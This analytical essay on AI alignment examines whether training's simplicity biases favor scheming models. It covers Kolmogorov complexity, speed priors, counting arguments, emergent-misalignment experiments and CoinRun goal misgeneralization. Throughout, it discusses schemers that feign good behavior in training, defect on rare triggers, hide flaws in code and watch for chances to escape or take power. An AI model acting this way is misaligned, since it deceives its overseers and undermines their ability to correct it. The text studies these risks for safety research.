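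The prediction changes slightly if the bias has a strength of exactly 1. Hydrogen would then be the most likely single goal, but each extra bit roughly doubles the number of possible goals while halving the probability of each, so the result could vary a good deal from one run to the next. That fits poorly with Hubinger's picture, in which every run converges on the same solution. Most of the possible goals would still be unrelated to gold coins, so Carlsmith's puzzle remains.

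Training might make some concepts easier to aim at than others. Carlsmith notes that "threat" probably seems simpler to people than "hydrogen" does, because threats mattered more to our ancestors. Similarly, "gold" might be a simpler goal than "hydrogen" for a model trained to look for coins. But the specified goal and the reward are also very prominent in training, so this would make them simpler too. Schemers could still have the simplest goal, but we would no longer have much reason to expect it to be much simpler than the specified goal or the reward.

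A strong bias toward simplicity would also undermine a schemer's reason for behaving well, which is to preserve its goal. Hubinger says that once a model is scheming, its goals "crystallize", since changing them would no longer improve its score. He makes an exception for regularization, which changes parameters for reasons other than the score. Weight decay, a common form, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If pressures like these favor simplicity strongly enough to decide which goal training selects, they should also keep simplifying a schemer's goal until it can't get any simpler. A model that wants gold, and expects further training to make it want hydrogen, has little to gain by behaving well.

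Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that the model would reason about what sort of model to be. On this view, there is some chance that training's biases favor a model like itself, so it should act as the favored model would and score well. Carlsmith is unconvinced, because a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest available already has evidence that the biases don't favor it.

Hubinger discusses crystallized goals under high path dependence and the simplicity of code under low path dependence, but he doesn't combine the two ideas. They are hard to combine. A strong bias toward simplicity is compatible with scheming if the schemer's goal is already as simple as possible, but then we should expect goals like having hydrogen. If the bias is weak, a schemer could keep its goal of having gold, but simplicity would no longer be much of a reason to expect scheming. A middle ground could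 exist if the bias mostly acts early, before the model understands that it is in training. But that would be a claim about the path training takes, and comparing finished models could not support it.

Existing cases of misplaced goals don't test the prediction. The agent that ran to the right instead of going to the coin had learned something closely tied to its training, but an unrelated goal would have made it score badly, because it couldn't take its training into account when planning.

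### Measuring the strength of the bias

The most direct test would be to train a model many times on data that two goals fit equally well, and count how often each goal results. Repeating this for pairs of goals with different gaps would show how quickly the odds grow with each bit, which is the strength a. If a is close to 1, a 50-bit gap would be too large to test this way, because the rarer goal would turn up about once in 10^15 runs. With an 8-bit gap it would turn up about once in 256, so a few thousand runs would be enough. Starting each run from the same pretrained model and training only a small adapter would take less compute, but it would measure the bias of adapter training, not of pretraining. Researchers would also need an independent way to measure how many bits separate the goals, and no standard method exists. Nobody appears to have run such a test on goals in a large model.

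Estimates of parameter-space volume are still far too coarse to detect a gap of 50 bits, which is one part in 24 million of the total that Scherlis and Belrose estimate for Pythia 31M. The error in that total is unknown. They suggest that future work measure the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behavior. This share is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behavior, so measuring it would avoid the question of whether training resembles sampling.

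They think training probably doesn't distribute the final parameters exactly as an ideal sampler would, because close to a solution it settles much faster in directions where the error rises steeply than in directions where the error is nearly flat. They find it more reasonable that the chance of ending up in a whole region of low error is proportional to the region's volume. That would be enough for volume to affect which goal training selects, if models with different goals lie in different regions.

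The strength of the bias probably also depends on the training method. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam, a popular alternative to plain SGD, learns faster but loses some of the bias toward simple functions, and that methods that seek flat regions strengthen it. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) asks whether a random network's simplicity bias is still visible after training, and reports that SGD with a low learning rate, which makes only small changes at each step, can fit the training data while keeping much of the influence of its starting point. How much of the initial bias remains may therefore depend on choices that developers make for other reasons.

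For large models, the evidence rules out neither a strength near 1 nor a strength of 0.01. If two goals score equally well and differ in complexity by 50 bits, a strength near 1 means training would almost certainly select the simpler one, while a strength of 0.01 makes the simpler one only about 40% more likely than the other.

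## Which conclusions reverse when the measure changes?

Even if researchers knew how strongly training favors simple goals, they would still need to know which goals count as simple. Some rankings of goals by simplicity reverse between families of measures, such as description length and computation time, and others can reverse within a single family. Description length is the clearest case of reversal within a family, because a theorem limits how much the choice of language can change a goal's description length.

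### Reordering goals by changing the language

In theoretical work, the description language is a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes machine U output x. According to the invariance theorem, for any universal machine U and any other machine V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

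K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V, a program that makes U imitate V. One exists because U is universal. If we put the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x, U will output x. The combined program is longer than K_V(x) only by the interpreter's length. That length is the same for every x, so it can serve as c, as Tromp explains in *Binary Lambda Calculus*.

If V is universal too, the same reasoning in the other direction gives a second constant, c′. The gap in complexity between two goals can then change by at most c + c′ bits when we switch languages. A goal that is simpler by more than c + c′ bits in one language is also simpler in the other, but the theorem doesn't rule out a reversal when the gap is smaller.

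It is easy to build a language that reverses a smaller gap. Suppose that on machine V, "maximize hydrogen" takes 20 bits and "be honest" takes 70. Define a new machine V* as follows:

- If the input is 0, V* outputs "be honest".
- If the input is 1 followed by a program p, V* runs p on V and outputs the result.

V* can do anything V can with one extra bit, so it is also universal. On V*, "be honest" takes 1 bit and "maximize hydrogen" takes 21. The same construction works for any goal, so for any two goals, there is a universal machine on which the first is simpler and another on which the second is simpler.

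Conditional complexity has the same problem. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* formally defines it as the length of a program for U, and we could rig U in the same way.

V* looks like cheating, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, say that machines of this kind should count as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt was to score machines by how easily they imitate each other and look for a stable set of scores, but no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but we would still have to choose the reference machine.

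Requiring a short interpreter wouldn't rule out V* anyway. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) describes a very compact language that can interpret itself in 210 bits. An interpreter for combinatory logic, a related language, takes 124 bits, and Tromp later wrote one for Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in 829 bits. If V were about as compact as Tromp's language, an interpreter for V* would need the 70-bit program for "be honest", an interpreter for V, and a little code to check the first bit. That comes to roughly 300 bits, which is more than the interpreter for Tromp's language and less than the one for Brainfuck, and neither language was designed with goals in mind.

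Carlsmith's estimate of pointer length allows a gap of at most 50 bits, less than a quarter of the length of Tromp's 210-bit interpreter. Tromp reports that the computer scientist Leonid Levin wanted a measure whose constants relative to other natural measures are at most a few hundred bits. Even with constants that small, the theorem doesn't settle whether a 50-bit gap will persist when the language changes.

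This leaves the order undecided but doesn't show that it reverses. Two ordinary languages might both add 200 bits to every goal, which would preserve all the gaps. Carlsmith observes that different measures often agree, but he declines to assume "simplicity realism", the view that they all imperfectly track one objective kind of simplicity. Without that assumption, someone who says that one goal is 50 bits simpler than another has to say which language they are using.

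### Claims about growth

Hubinger's main claim in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is harder to reverse by changing the measure, because it concerns what happens as the specified goal gets more complicated. Every goal except the schemer's then gets longer. Suppose that a schemer's goal takes 30 bits in one language, and that the constants for translating between that language and another, one for each direction, add up to 1,000 bits. Once the specified goal takes more than 1,030 bits in the first language, the schemer's goal must be shorter in the second language too. Larger constants would raise that threshold, but a complicated enough goal would still exceed it.

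This works only if we choose the language before the specified goal starts to grow. Otherwise we could build a new V* for each specified goal and give that goal a one-bit program. The interpreters for these machines would keep getting longer, because each has to contain its goal, so no single constant would cover them all. In a parallel case, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes an idealized agent indifferent between all its possible actions for a set number of steps. They note that the construction stops working if the agent's life gets longer while the machine stays the same.

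The growth claim can fail in any language if there is a limit to how long an adequate pointer needs to be. If 50 bits are always enough, a schemer with a 30-bit goal can never be more than 20 bits simpler than a model that uses the pointer, however complicated the specified goal becomes. A change of language could easily reverse a 20-bit gap. So the growth claim holds whatever the language for models with a built-in goal, but for models with a pointer it depends on Hubinger's further claim that adequate pointers keep getting longer.

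### When more data cannot correct a bad language

The choice of language does limited harm to prediction. Solomonoff induction, the idealized prediction method mentioned earlier, makes a limited number of mistakes, and the limit depends on the description length of the sequence it is predicting. A worse language adds only a constant to that limit, so the predictor recovers after enough data.

Leike and Hutter prove that the same isn't true of agents. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that weights possible environments by simplicity and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They choose an arbitrary policy and build a language in which one environment is very simple. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. In symbols, the agent's beliefs are

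½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ν is the punishing environment, ξ is the usual mixture of all environments, and ε is a small number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent expects to get at most ε/(1+ε) by deviating, because it gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/(1+ε). It therefore keeps to the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above ε.

The change of language can be small in one direction, since running the original machine on the rigged one takes only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits if ε is 0.001. Yet the agent could get stuck with a policy that predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right. More experience doesn't help, because an agent that never deviates from that policy can't tell ν from ξ.

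AIXI is not a neural network, and nobody suggests that training uses such a perverse language. But a bias toward one kind of goal is hard to correct for a similar reason. The reassuring result about prediction depends on mistakes that reveal the bias, and a schemer that behaves just like an honest model in training makes no such mistakes. Any effect the choice of language has on the initial odds of a schemer over an honest model will therefore remain at the end of training.

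### Schemers and computation time

Measuring complexity by computation time instead of description length shifts the advantage from schemers to models that don't scheme. A schemer may have the simpler goal, but it has to do extra reasoning, which Carlsmith divides into three parts. The schemer must decide that behaving well in training serves its long-term goal, and it must keep checking whether it could now escape or take power. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in code, it must do that work and avoid getting caught.

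People who worry most about scheming tend to think all of this is easy for a capable model. Carlsmith finds that plausible for deciding to behave well, but less so for checking whether an opportunity to defect is real. He compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a police state where the police constantly set traps and control much of the information people see. More checking makes the schemer less likely to fall for a trap, but it leaves less attention for the assigned task and may lower the schemer's score. The schemer could instead wait for an unmistakable opportunity, but by then it might have helped its developers make AI systems safer. Active sabotage takes the most effort, although a schemer can choose not to attempt it.

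Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters its simpler goal saves. If a network can take at most 10,000 sequential steps per input, and deciding to behave well takes ten of them, scheming uses at least 0.1% of the available computation. He estimates that having honesty as a goal takes at most a millionth of a model's parameters, or 0.0001%, so the schemer's disadvantage in computation is a thousand times its advantage in parameters. With his estimate of 50 parameters for a pointer in a trillion-parameter model, the ratio would be 20 million. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal.

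The comparison treats 1% of a model's computation as roughly equivalent to 1% of its parameters, which nobody has established. It also depends on how the model works. If the model can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, the reasoning may add almost no time. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, along with models that have some form of memory and don't need to repeat the decision for every input. If a model writes 10,000 tokens, takes 10,000 steps for each, and decides to cooperate only once, the ten steps for that decision are 0.00001% of the total. That is a tenth of the parameter share in Carlsmith's first estimate, though still about 2,000 times the share for a pointer. Checking for opportunities could add much more, because the model may have to do it repeatedly.

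Both differences matter only if training is sensitive to them. Carlsmith says that other choices, such as how much room a model gets for written reasoning or when developers stop training, could easily outweigh either one. His comparison fits best with the view that simplicity matters because it saves capacity. If training instead resembles random sampling, the number of bits matters rather than their share of the model. Extra steps would then make the schemer less likely only if they reduced its score or its parameter-space volume, and Carlsmith's percentages don't show how much they would reduce either.

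### The exchange rate between bits and steps

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three imaginary programs on both measures at once:

- An honest program stores a good approximation of the specified goal and pursues it directly.
- A slow schemer stores only the simplest possible goal and works out everything else each time it runs, including what its developers want.
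- A fast schemer stores both its own goal and the approximation. It pursues the approximation unless it detects that training is over, for example by finding the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor.

The fast schemer is slightly longer than the honest program because it has to store a second goal and a test, and slightly slower because it has to run the test, so it is more complex on both measures. This result is useful because many stories about scheming involve a trigger like this test. The slow schemer is shorter than the honest program but takes more time, so which of the two is simpler depends on how many bits the measure adds for each extra step.

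Suppose the slow schemer is 50 bits shorter than the honest program but takes 10 more steps. If each step counts as one bit, the schemer is simpler by 40 bits. At five bits per step the two programs tie, and above that the honest one is simpler. Levin instead proposed adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that doubling the time adds one bit. If the honest program takes 10,000 steps, the schemer's 10 extra steps add only about 0.0014 bits, and it keeps nearly its whole advantage. The schemer would stay simpler until it took about 10^15 times as many steps as the honest program.

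No developer would tolerate that, so Levin's rule can't be a complete description of real training. Networks usually have a fixed number of layers, which limits their sequential steps rather than imposing a gradual penalty. The post proposes starting with a low limit and raising it only until the model performs well. The honest program should be the first to fit under the limit. This would work only if the honest program is faster and a limit low enough to exclude the schemer still leaves enough time for difficult tasks.

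The post also argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than working it out again, because working it out means considering many wrong answers. It calls this a vague intuition. The argument breaks down for systems that keep memories between tasks, since a schemer could reason once and reuse the result indefinitely. Developers who want a speed penalty to work against scheming therefore have a reason to avoid such memories.

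### Parameters for the whole network

Parameter simplicity favors the schemer if we count only the parameters that hold its goal, but it may favor the honest model if we count the whole network. With Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer and one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters on its goal. A single neuron in a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs has about 10,000 parameters. If the schemer needed one extra neuron of this size to decide when to betray its developers, it would add about 200 times as many parameters as it had saved.

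A schemer might not need dedicated machinery if general planning ability is enough. Nobody has measured how much it would need, and the saving is so small that even a modest amount would reverse the ranking.

Unused machinery could also count against a schemer. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a schemer may never have a reason to do anything in training except earn reward. Its other tendencies could then disappear, leaving a model whose only goal is reward. A network without circuits for situations that never arise is simpler as a whole, even if "get reward" is no simpler as a goal. Carlsmith describes a similar process, in which a schemer might store the conclusion "do well in training" to avoid working it out again, and SGD might then keep the conclusion but remove the goal that led to it. In both cases, simplicity favors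 replacing the schemer, but not necessarily with a model that has the specified goal.

### General motives and bundles of habits

Changing the measure also reverses the conclusion about whether a model will have one general motive at all. Mallen and Shlegeris compare schemers with two other kinds of model that could earn top scores. "Fitness-seekers" want to be selected by training, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward. The other kind has a "kludge" of narrower motives and habits, such as passing the tests in programming tasks and pleasing the grader in conversations, which together earn as much reward as a general motive would.

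A simplicity measure favors schemers and fitness-seekers over bundles of habits, because one general motive covers every situation and so may take fewer parameters. A speed measure reverses this, because a model with a habit of writing code that passes the tests doesn't have to work out why that is a good idea. Speed also favors fitness-seekers over schemers, because schemers have the longest chain of reasoning between their goal and their behavior.

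Even when the measure is the simplicity of the whole network, either a set of habits or a general motive could be simpler, depending on how many kinds of task the training includes. Suppose that each habit takes 40 bits, while a general motive takes 50 bits plus 1,000 for the extra machinery that turns it into suitable behavior. With ten kinds of training task, the habits take 400 bits and the general motive takes 1,050. With a thousand kinds, the habits take 40,000 and the general motive still takes 1,050. If a capable model needs the machinery anyway, the general motive adds only 50 bits and is simpler from the second kind of task onward. Mallen and Shlegeris think a bundle of motives could be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward, perhaps with one motive for each. Unfamiliar tasks favor general motives, because a model that can already predict what would earn reward can act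 on that before it has developed a suitable habit.

Carlsmith gives another reason why habits might win, though he considers it speculative. He imagines two equally intelligent people stacking bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the money in order to make paperclips. He would bet on the brick lover to stack better, because that person would develop many tastes and shortcuts specific to bricks. A model whose mental resources are all directed at the task might likewise outperform one that pursues it as a means to something else.

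A schemer could be nearly as fast on average as a model with only habits if it used fast habits for routine work and reasoned about its long-term goal only when something unusual happened. Its longest computation would still be longer. Evidence that favors habits also doesn't show that a model is safe. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, some bundles of habits could still lead a model to take over the world if it had the opportunity, while others would leave it behaving much as it did in training.

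### Rare triggers

Average and worst-case sensitivity belong to the same family of measures but can produce opposite rankings, as in the earlier example of a schemer with a single trigger. The disagreement becomes extreme when triggers are rarer.

Suppose that a schemer betrays its developers only when 20 separate signs agree, each written as a 1. For each input, count the digits that would change the answer if we flipped them. The count is 20 for the input with twenty 1s, 1 for each of the 20 inputs with a single 0, and 0 everywhere else. The average is

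(20 + 20) / 2^20 ≈ 0.00004,

and the worst case is 20. A function that copies its first digit has a count of 1 at every input, so it scores 1 on both measures. The trigger is about 26,000 times as simple as copying a digit by the average and 20 times as complex by the worst case.

The problem for Belrose and Pope's low-frequency argument gets worse as the trigger gets rarer. The average is about 0.02 with 10 signs and about 0.00000006 with 30. A schemer that waits for more evidence before acting would therefore count as simpler.

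Worst-case sensitivity helps their argument less than it seems to. It is a maximum, so adding an exception raises it only if the new exception is sharper than any the model already has. A useful model needs sharp exceptions. For example, it may have to accept one 20-character password and reject every password that differs from it by one character. If the model's worst-case sensitivity is already 20, another exception with 20 conditions won't raise it.

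### A case that researchers have measured

Researchers have compared two rival solutions in real language models, although neither was a schemer. *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (2025) studied why emergent misalignment occurs, using models trained on bad medical advice. Two simple rules would fit this data: "give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical". After ordinary training on 6,000 examples, the models gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones.

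The narrow rule was hard to teach. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work, because the model either became generally misaligned or hardly learned to give bad medical advice. Penalizing any change in the model's answers on other subjects did work. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They then compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of small trained addition to the model, including adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. The general solutions had lower error on the medical data and typically needed a smaller parameter norm (the overall size of the trained parameter values). They were also more robust to random noise added to those parameters. When the researchers removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it drifted back to the general solution.

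By several measures, the general solution is simpler than the narrow one. It takes fewer words to state, requires a smaller change to the model's parameters, and tolerates more noise, which suggests that it occupies a larger region of parameter space. But the ranking reverses when simplicity is measured by how little the model's behavior changes, because the general solution changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions. Anyone who equates simplicity with staying close to the original model therefore has to specify whether they mean distance in parameters or in behavior.

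The two solutions didn't fit the data equally well, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity. One commenter on the post noted that the narrow model was subject to an extra penalty, so its higher error on the medical examples is unsurprising. Another explanation is that a model following the narrow rule has to judge whether each question is medical. When that is uncertain, as with jaw pain that could be a medical or a dental problem, the model assigns a lower probability to the bad answer, which worsens its score. A more complicated rule can thus score worse because there are more ways to get it wrong. If that holds generally, simpler goals might perform better, in addition to being favored by any built-in bias. A schemer's plan also has more ways to fail than a plan to do the task directly.

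Other experiments partly support the result. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for alternative solutions using 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. No run fit the training data as well and was better aligned on other subjects. But in the experiments described earlier, training all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code produced almost no general misalignment. Which solution is easier to learn may therefore depend on how much of the model training can change. Rao and colleagues also say there is only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of emergent misalignment.

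The table brings together the comparisons by measure. "Favors" means that the measure ranks that side as simpler.

| Comparison | Measure | Favors | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer or built-in specified goal | Description length of the goal | Schemer, once the specified goal is complicated enough | High, in any language chosen beforehand |
| Schemer or pointer to the specified goal | Description length given the world model | Undecided | A gap of 50 bits or less could reverse with the language |
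| Schemer or specified goal | Parameters that hold the goal | Schemer, slightly | Low, because it rests on rough estimates of pointer length |
| Schemer or specified goal | Parameters of the whole network | Specified goal, if scheming needs machinery of its own | Low, because nobody has measured that machinery |
| Schemer or specified goal | Computation time | Specified goal | Fairly high for the direction, low for the size |
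| Schemer or specified goal | Average sensitivity | Neither, if the trigger is rare | High |
| Schemer or specified goal | Worst-case sensitivity | Specified goal, if the trigger is sharper than anything else the model does | Low |
| Schemer or specified goal | Parameter-space volume | Unknown | Nobody has measured it for goals |
| General motive or bundle of habits | Number of parameters | General motive, if training is varied | Moderate |
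| General motive or bundle of habits | Computation time | Habits | Moderate, because a model with a general motive can also use habits |
| General or narrow misalignment | Parameter norm and tolerance of noise | General | Measured, but only for small additions to a model |
| General or narrow misalignment | Change in the model's answers | Narrow | Measured in the same experiments |

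## Is it true under every reasonable measure that most goals are misaligned?

A comparison between two particular goals often reverses when the measure changes. A claim about goals in general might hold up better. The boldest is that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable measure, where a measure is a rule for how much weight each goal gets. (Any complexity measure supplies one if each extra bit halves a goal's weight.) A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, granted that nobody can count goals without a measure, but thought the choice hardly matters because "for all measures that seem reasonable or that we can reasonably well-define", AI systems seem to care about something other than human values.

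### The strict and hazy counting arguments

The claim belongs to a family of counting arguments. Carlsmith sets out the best-known one, which concerns schemers, using his example of a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins:

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want gold coins on the episode, or something that goes along with them very closely, or the reward itself.
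2. A schemer can want almost anything over the long term, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as scheming is a good way to get it.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The argument counts only models that earn high reward, so it already allows for some of the selection that training does. This restriction is meant to avoid the mistake in a cruder version of the reasoning, which would also imply that nobody can build a car, because almost no arrangement of car parts is a car.

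Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. Its last step works only if SGD is about equally likely to choose any of the high-scoring models, and he sees no good reason to assume that. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if we give every restaurant the same weight, but 50% if we give each cuisine the same weight because we don't know which he prefers.

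He also points out that a huge ratio may be easy to overcome. Suppose schemers' goals outnumber all other goals by 2^100 to 1, and one step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals in play. A hundred steps would then cancel the ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. This assumes that something in training favors the non-schemer. If the two kinds of model score equally well and gradient descent doesn't otherwise favor either, extra steps won't select one over the other.

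The hazy counting argument does influence Carlsmith. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think training avoids schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals matters here only because it makes scheming a hypothesis worth taking seriously. He wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a model plays along in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that requires such a particular goal. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, but it accounts for a good part of his estimate of about 25% that training a capable, goal-directed model with today's basic methods would produce a schemer.

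Both arguments compare schemers with all other models, but those models can be misaligned too, like the one that chases gold cupcakes. "Most goals are misaligned" is therefore easier to defend than "most goals lead to scheming", and also less alarming.

### An argument that networks can't learn addition

Belrose and Pope respond with a parody. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so by the parody's reasoning, SGD should produce one.

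Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right. Belrose and Pope say the share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. The network learned to add even though a rough calculation by hand puts this share at one in 10^185,000,000.

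The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better. Networks generalize well even though they can represent functions that generalize badly. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data, and found such networks close to the ones that SGD normally reaches. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%.

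Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Treating a die's six faces as equally likely works, but treating all the angles at which it could come to rest as equally likely implies that dice should regularly balance on their corners. Dividing the outcomes into only "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half.

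One way to defend the principle of indifference is to adopt the philosopher Michael Huemer's rule of applying it only to the variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behavior, we could spread our weight evenly over goals but not over behaviors, and the parody would no longer match the argument about schemers. Belrose and Pope answer that goals don't explain behavior, because a "goal" is our summary of it. Even if they are wrong, a network's parameters explain both its goals and its behavior, so Huemer's rule seems to require an even spread over parameters, which isn't an even spread over goals.

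The parody defeats the strict argument as stated. Belrose and Pope think it defeats the hazy one equally, since people could once have said that there are "lots of ways" to overfit. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a companion post from March 2024, says counting arguments provide about zero evidence for scheming. That seems too strong for the hazy version, which applies only when we lack a good reason to expect otherwise. We now have such a reason for overfitting, because researchers can test networks on new data and see that they generalize. A schemer would pass the equivalent test, so passing it wouldn't give us the same reassurance.

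### Counting parameter settings

Hubinger replied in the comments that the counting arguments he likes had always been about parameter settings, and that counting functions directly doesn't work. The parameter settings that generalize can outnumber the ones that memorize, as in his example of programs that learn a line.

A critic objected that Hubinger's talk hadn't counted this way. In the talk, Hubinger said there was essentially only one model of the Christ type, the kind with the specified goal built in. But reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of 5,000 neurons has about 10^16,325 possible orders. Hubinger said the talk had presented the argument at a very high level.

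The reply still relies on indifference, but about bits instead of programs. The usual way to derive a preference for short programs is to let a fair coin choose every bit of the program. A particular 100-bit program then has a probability of 2^(−100), and a particular 600-bit program has a probability of 2^(−600). Indifference about bits therefore means a very strong preference for shorter programs. Hubinger's critics said that this is no longer indifference and builds in an assumption about what is likely. They are right that it builds in an assumption, but the argument's prediction that networks generalize depends on that assumption.

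The reply saves counting arguments from the parody, but it means that the variety of goals that could motivate scheming is no longer evidence by itself. The argument now depends on how much of parameter space, or how much weight under some other measure, belongs to models with those goals, and nobody has measured that. Carlsmith had conceded part of this in a footnote, where he wrote that the space of goals seems infinite and needs a measure, and that "count" is a loose stand-in for one.

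### What the coin experiment shows

The commenter who made the claim about all reasonable measures restated it in terms of networks. They said that among the solutions that fit the training data and that networks tend to learn, those that generalize badly vastly outweigh those that generalize as intended.

Another participant asked why this wouldn't rule out everything deep learning already does. Image classifiers and speech synthesizers also depend on networks generalizing well, and chatbots taught to follow instructions in English follow them in other languages too. The participant also gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the chance of heads is between about 57% and 63%, because the data make those values far more probable than the rest.

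Their main evidence was CoinRun, the coin game described earlier, where placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels corrected the learned goal. The agent could have learned one of astronomically many strange rules that matched the training levels and failed elsewhere. These rules are more complicated than "get the coin", and the agent didn't learn one.

Moving the coin in some of the levels did not completely fix the problem, since Langosco and colleagues found that moving it in more of them helped further. In their maze experiment, an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

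Success rates in this game are also easy to misread. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, and it still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had moved. But an agent that just moved right, sometimes jumping, came within 3.63 points of that rate. The trained agent's small lead might have come from dodging monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agents did miss the coin slightly less often than one that couldn't see it, so the coin may have influenced them even though its position hadn't varied in training.

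The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three simple maze worlds and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a proxy required different moves. In one world, about 1% was enough for ordinary training to produce the intended goal. The other two needed around 10%. Their theory explains why a small share can fail: if only 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training that stops within 1% of the best possible score may produce that agent.

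They also tested methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly whenever the cheese has moved, so these methods pick out the levels that correct it. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score for each level, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

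These results are strong evidence against any measure that gives each possible policy equal weight. Measures that favor simple goals can explain both the failure and the repair. "Go right" was simple and fit the original levels. Once a few levels contradicted it, "get the coin" was the simplest goal that fit all the levels.

These results are much less informative about schemers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and can reward the right behavior there. For a schemer, the only such level would be one that convinces it training is over. Another commenter noted that scheming is far beyond the abilities of the agents in CoinRun.

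A commenter on the original essay suggested that deep learning succeeds because developers have learned to guess how networks will generalize. This alternative explanation doesn't require networks to be inclined toward what people want. When a system does the wrong thing, developers work out what the data lacked, add it and try again, as happened in the coin experiment. This method works for failures that developers can see.

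### Random chords and random minds

The May 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* disputes the idea that "most goals" has a definite meaning, using a paradox named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle), how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

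| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | With a corner of the triangle at the first point, the second falls on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle | The point is in the half of the radius nearer the center | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point in the disk and make it the chord's midpoint | The point is inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

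Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and each gives a different answer. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until we know how the sampling works. Talking about the share of goals that are friendly already reduces a complicated mind to a point in a simpler space, which can distort proportions as badly as a flat map that makes Greenland look nearly as big as Africa. The post doesn't reject all counting arguments, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

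A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level. There are many ways to set up the sample space, the commenter argued, and minds that value human happiness take up a large share in almost none of them unless we put in a lot of very specific information. The author answered that this was "just a counting argument about counting arguments". Saying that almost all sample spaces have some property requires a way to count sample spaces, which raises the same question.

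The rejoinder is logically correct, and it applies to Bertrand's chords too. All three methods give a probability of at most one half, but other methods can exceed that limit. One draws a random number between 0 and 1, raises it to the tenth power, and places the chord's midpoint at that distance from the center of a circle of radius 1. The chord is then longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle 93% of the time. Whether that method is "reasonable" depends on how somebody actually draws the chords.

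Still, the commenter's reply has some merit. The three answers in the table differ by at most a factor of two. A claim that something is extremely rare can also stay true under a change of measure that would make a precise estimate wrong. If friendly goals had a weight of one in 10^15 under one measure, their weight could be a million times larger under another and still be only one in a billion.

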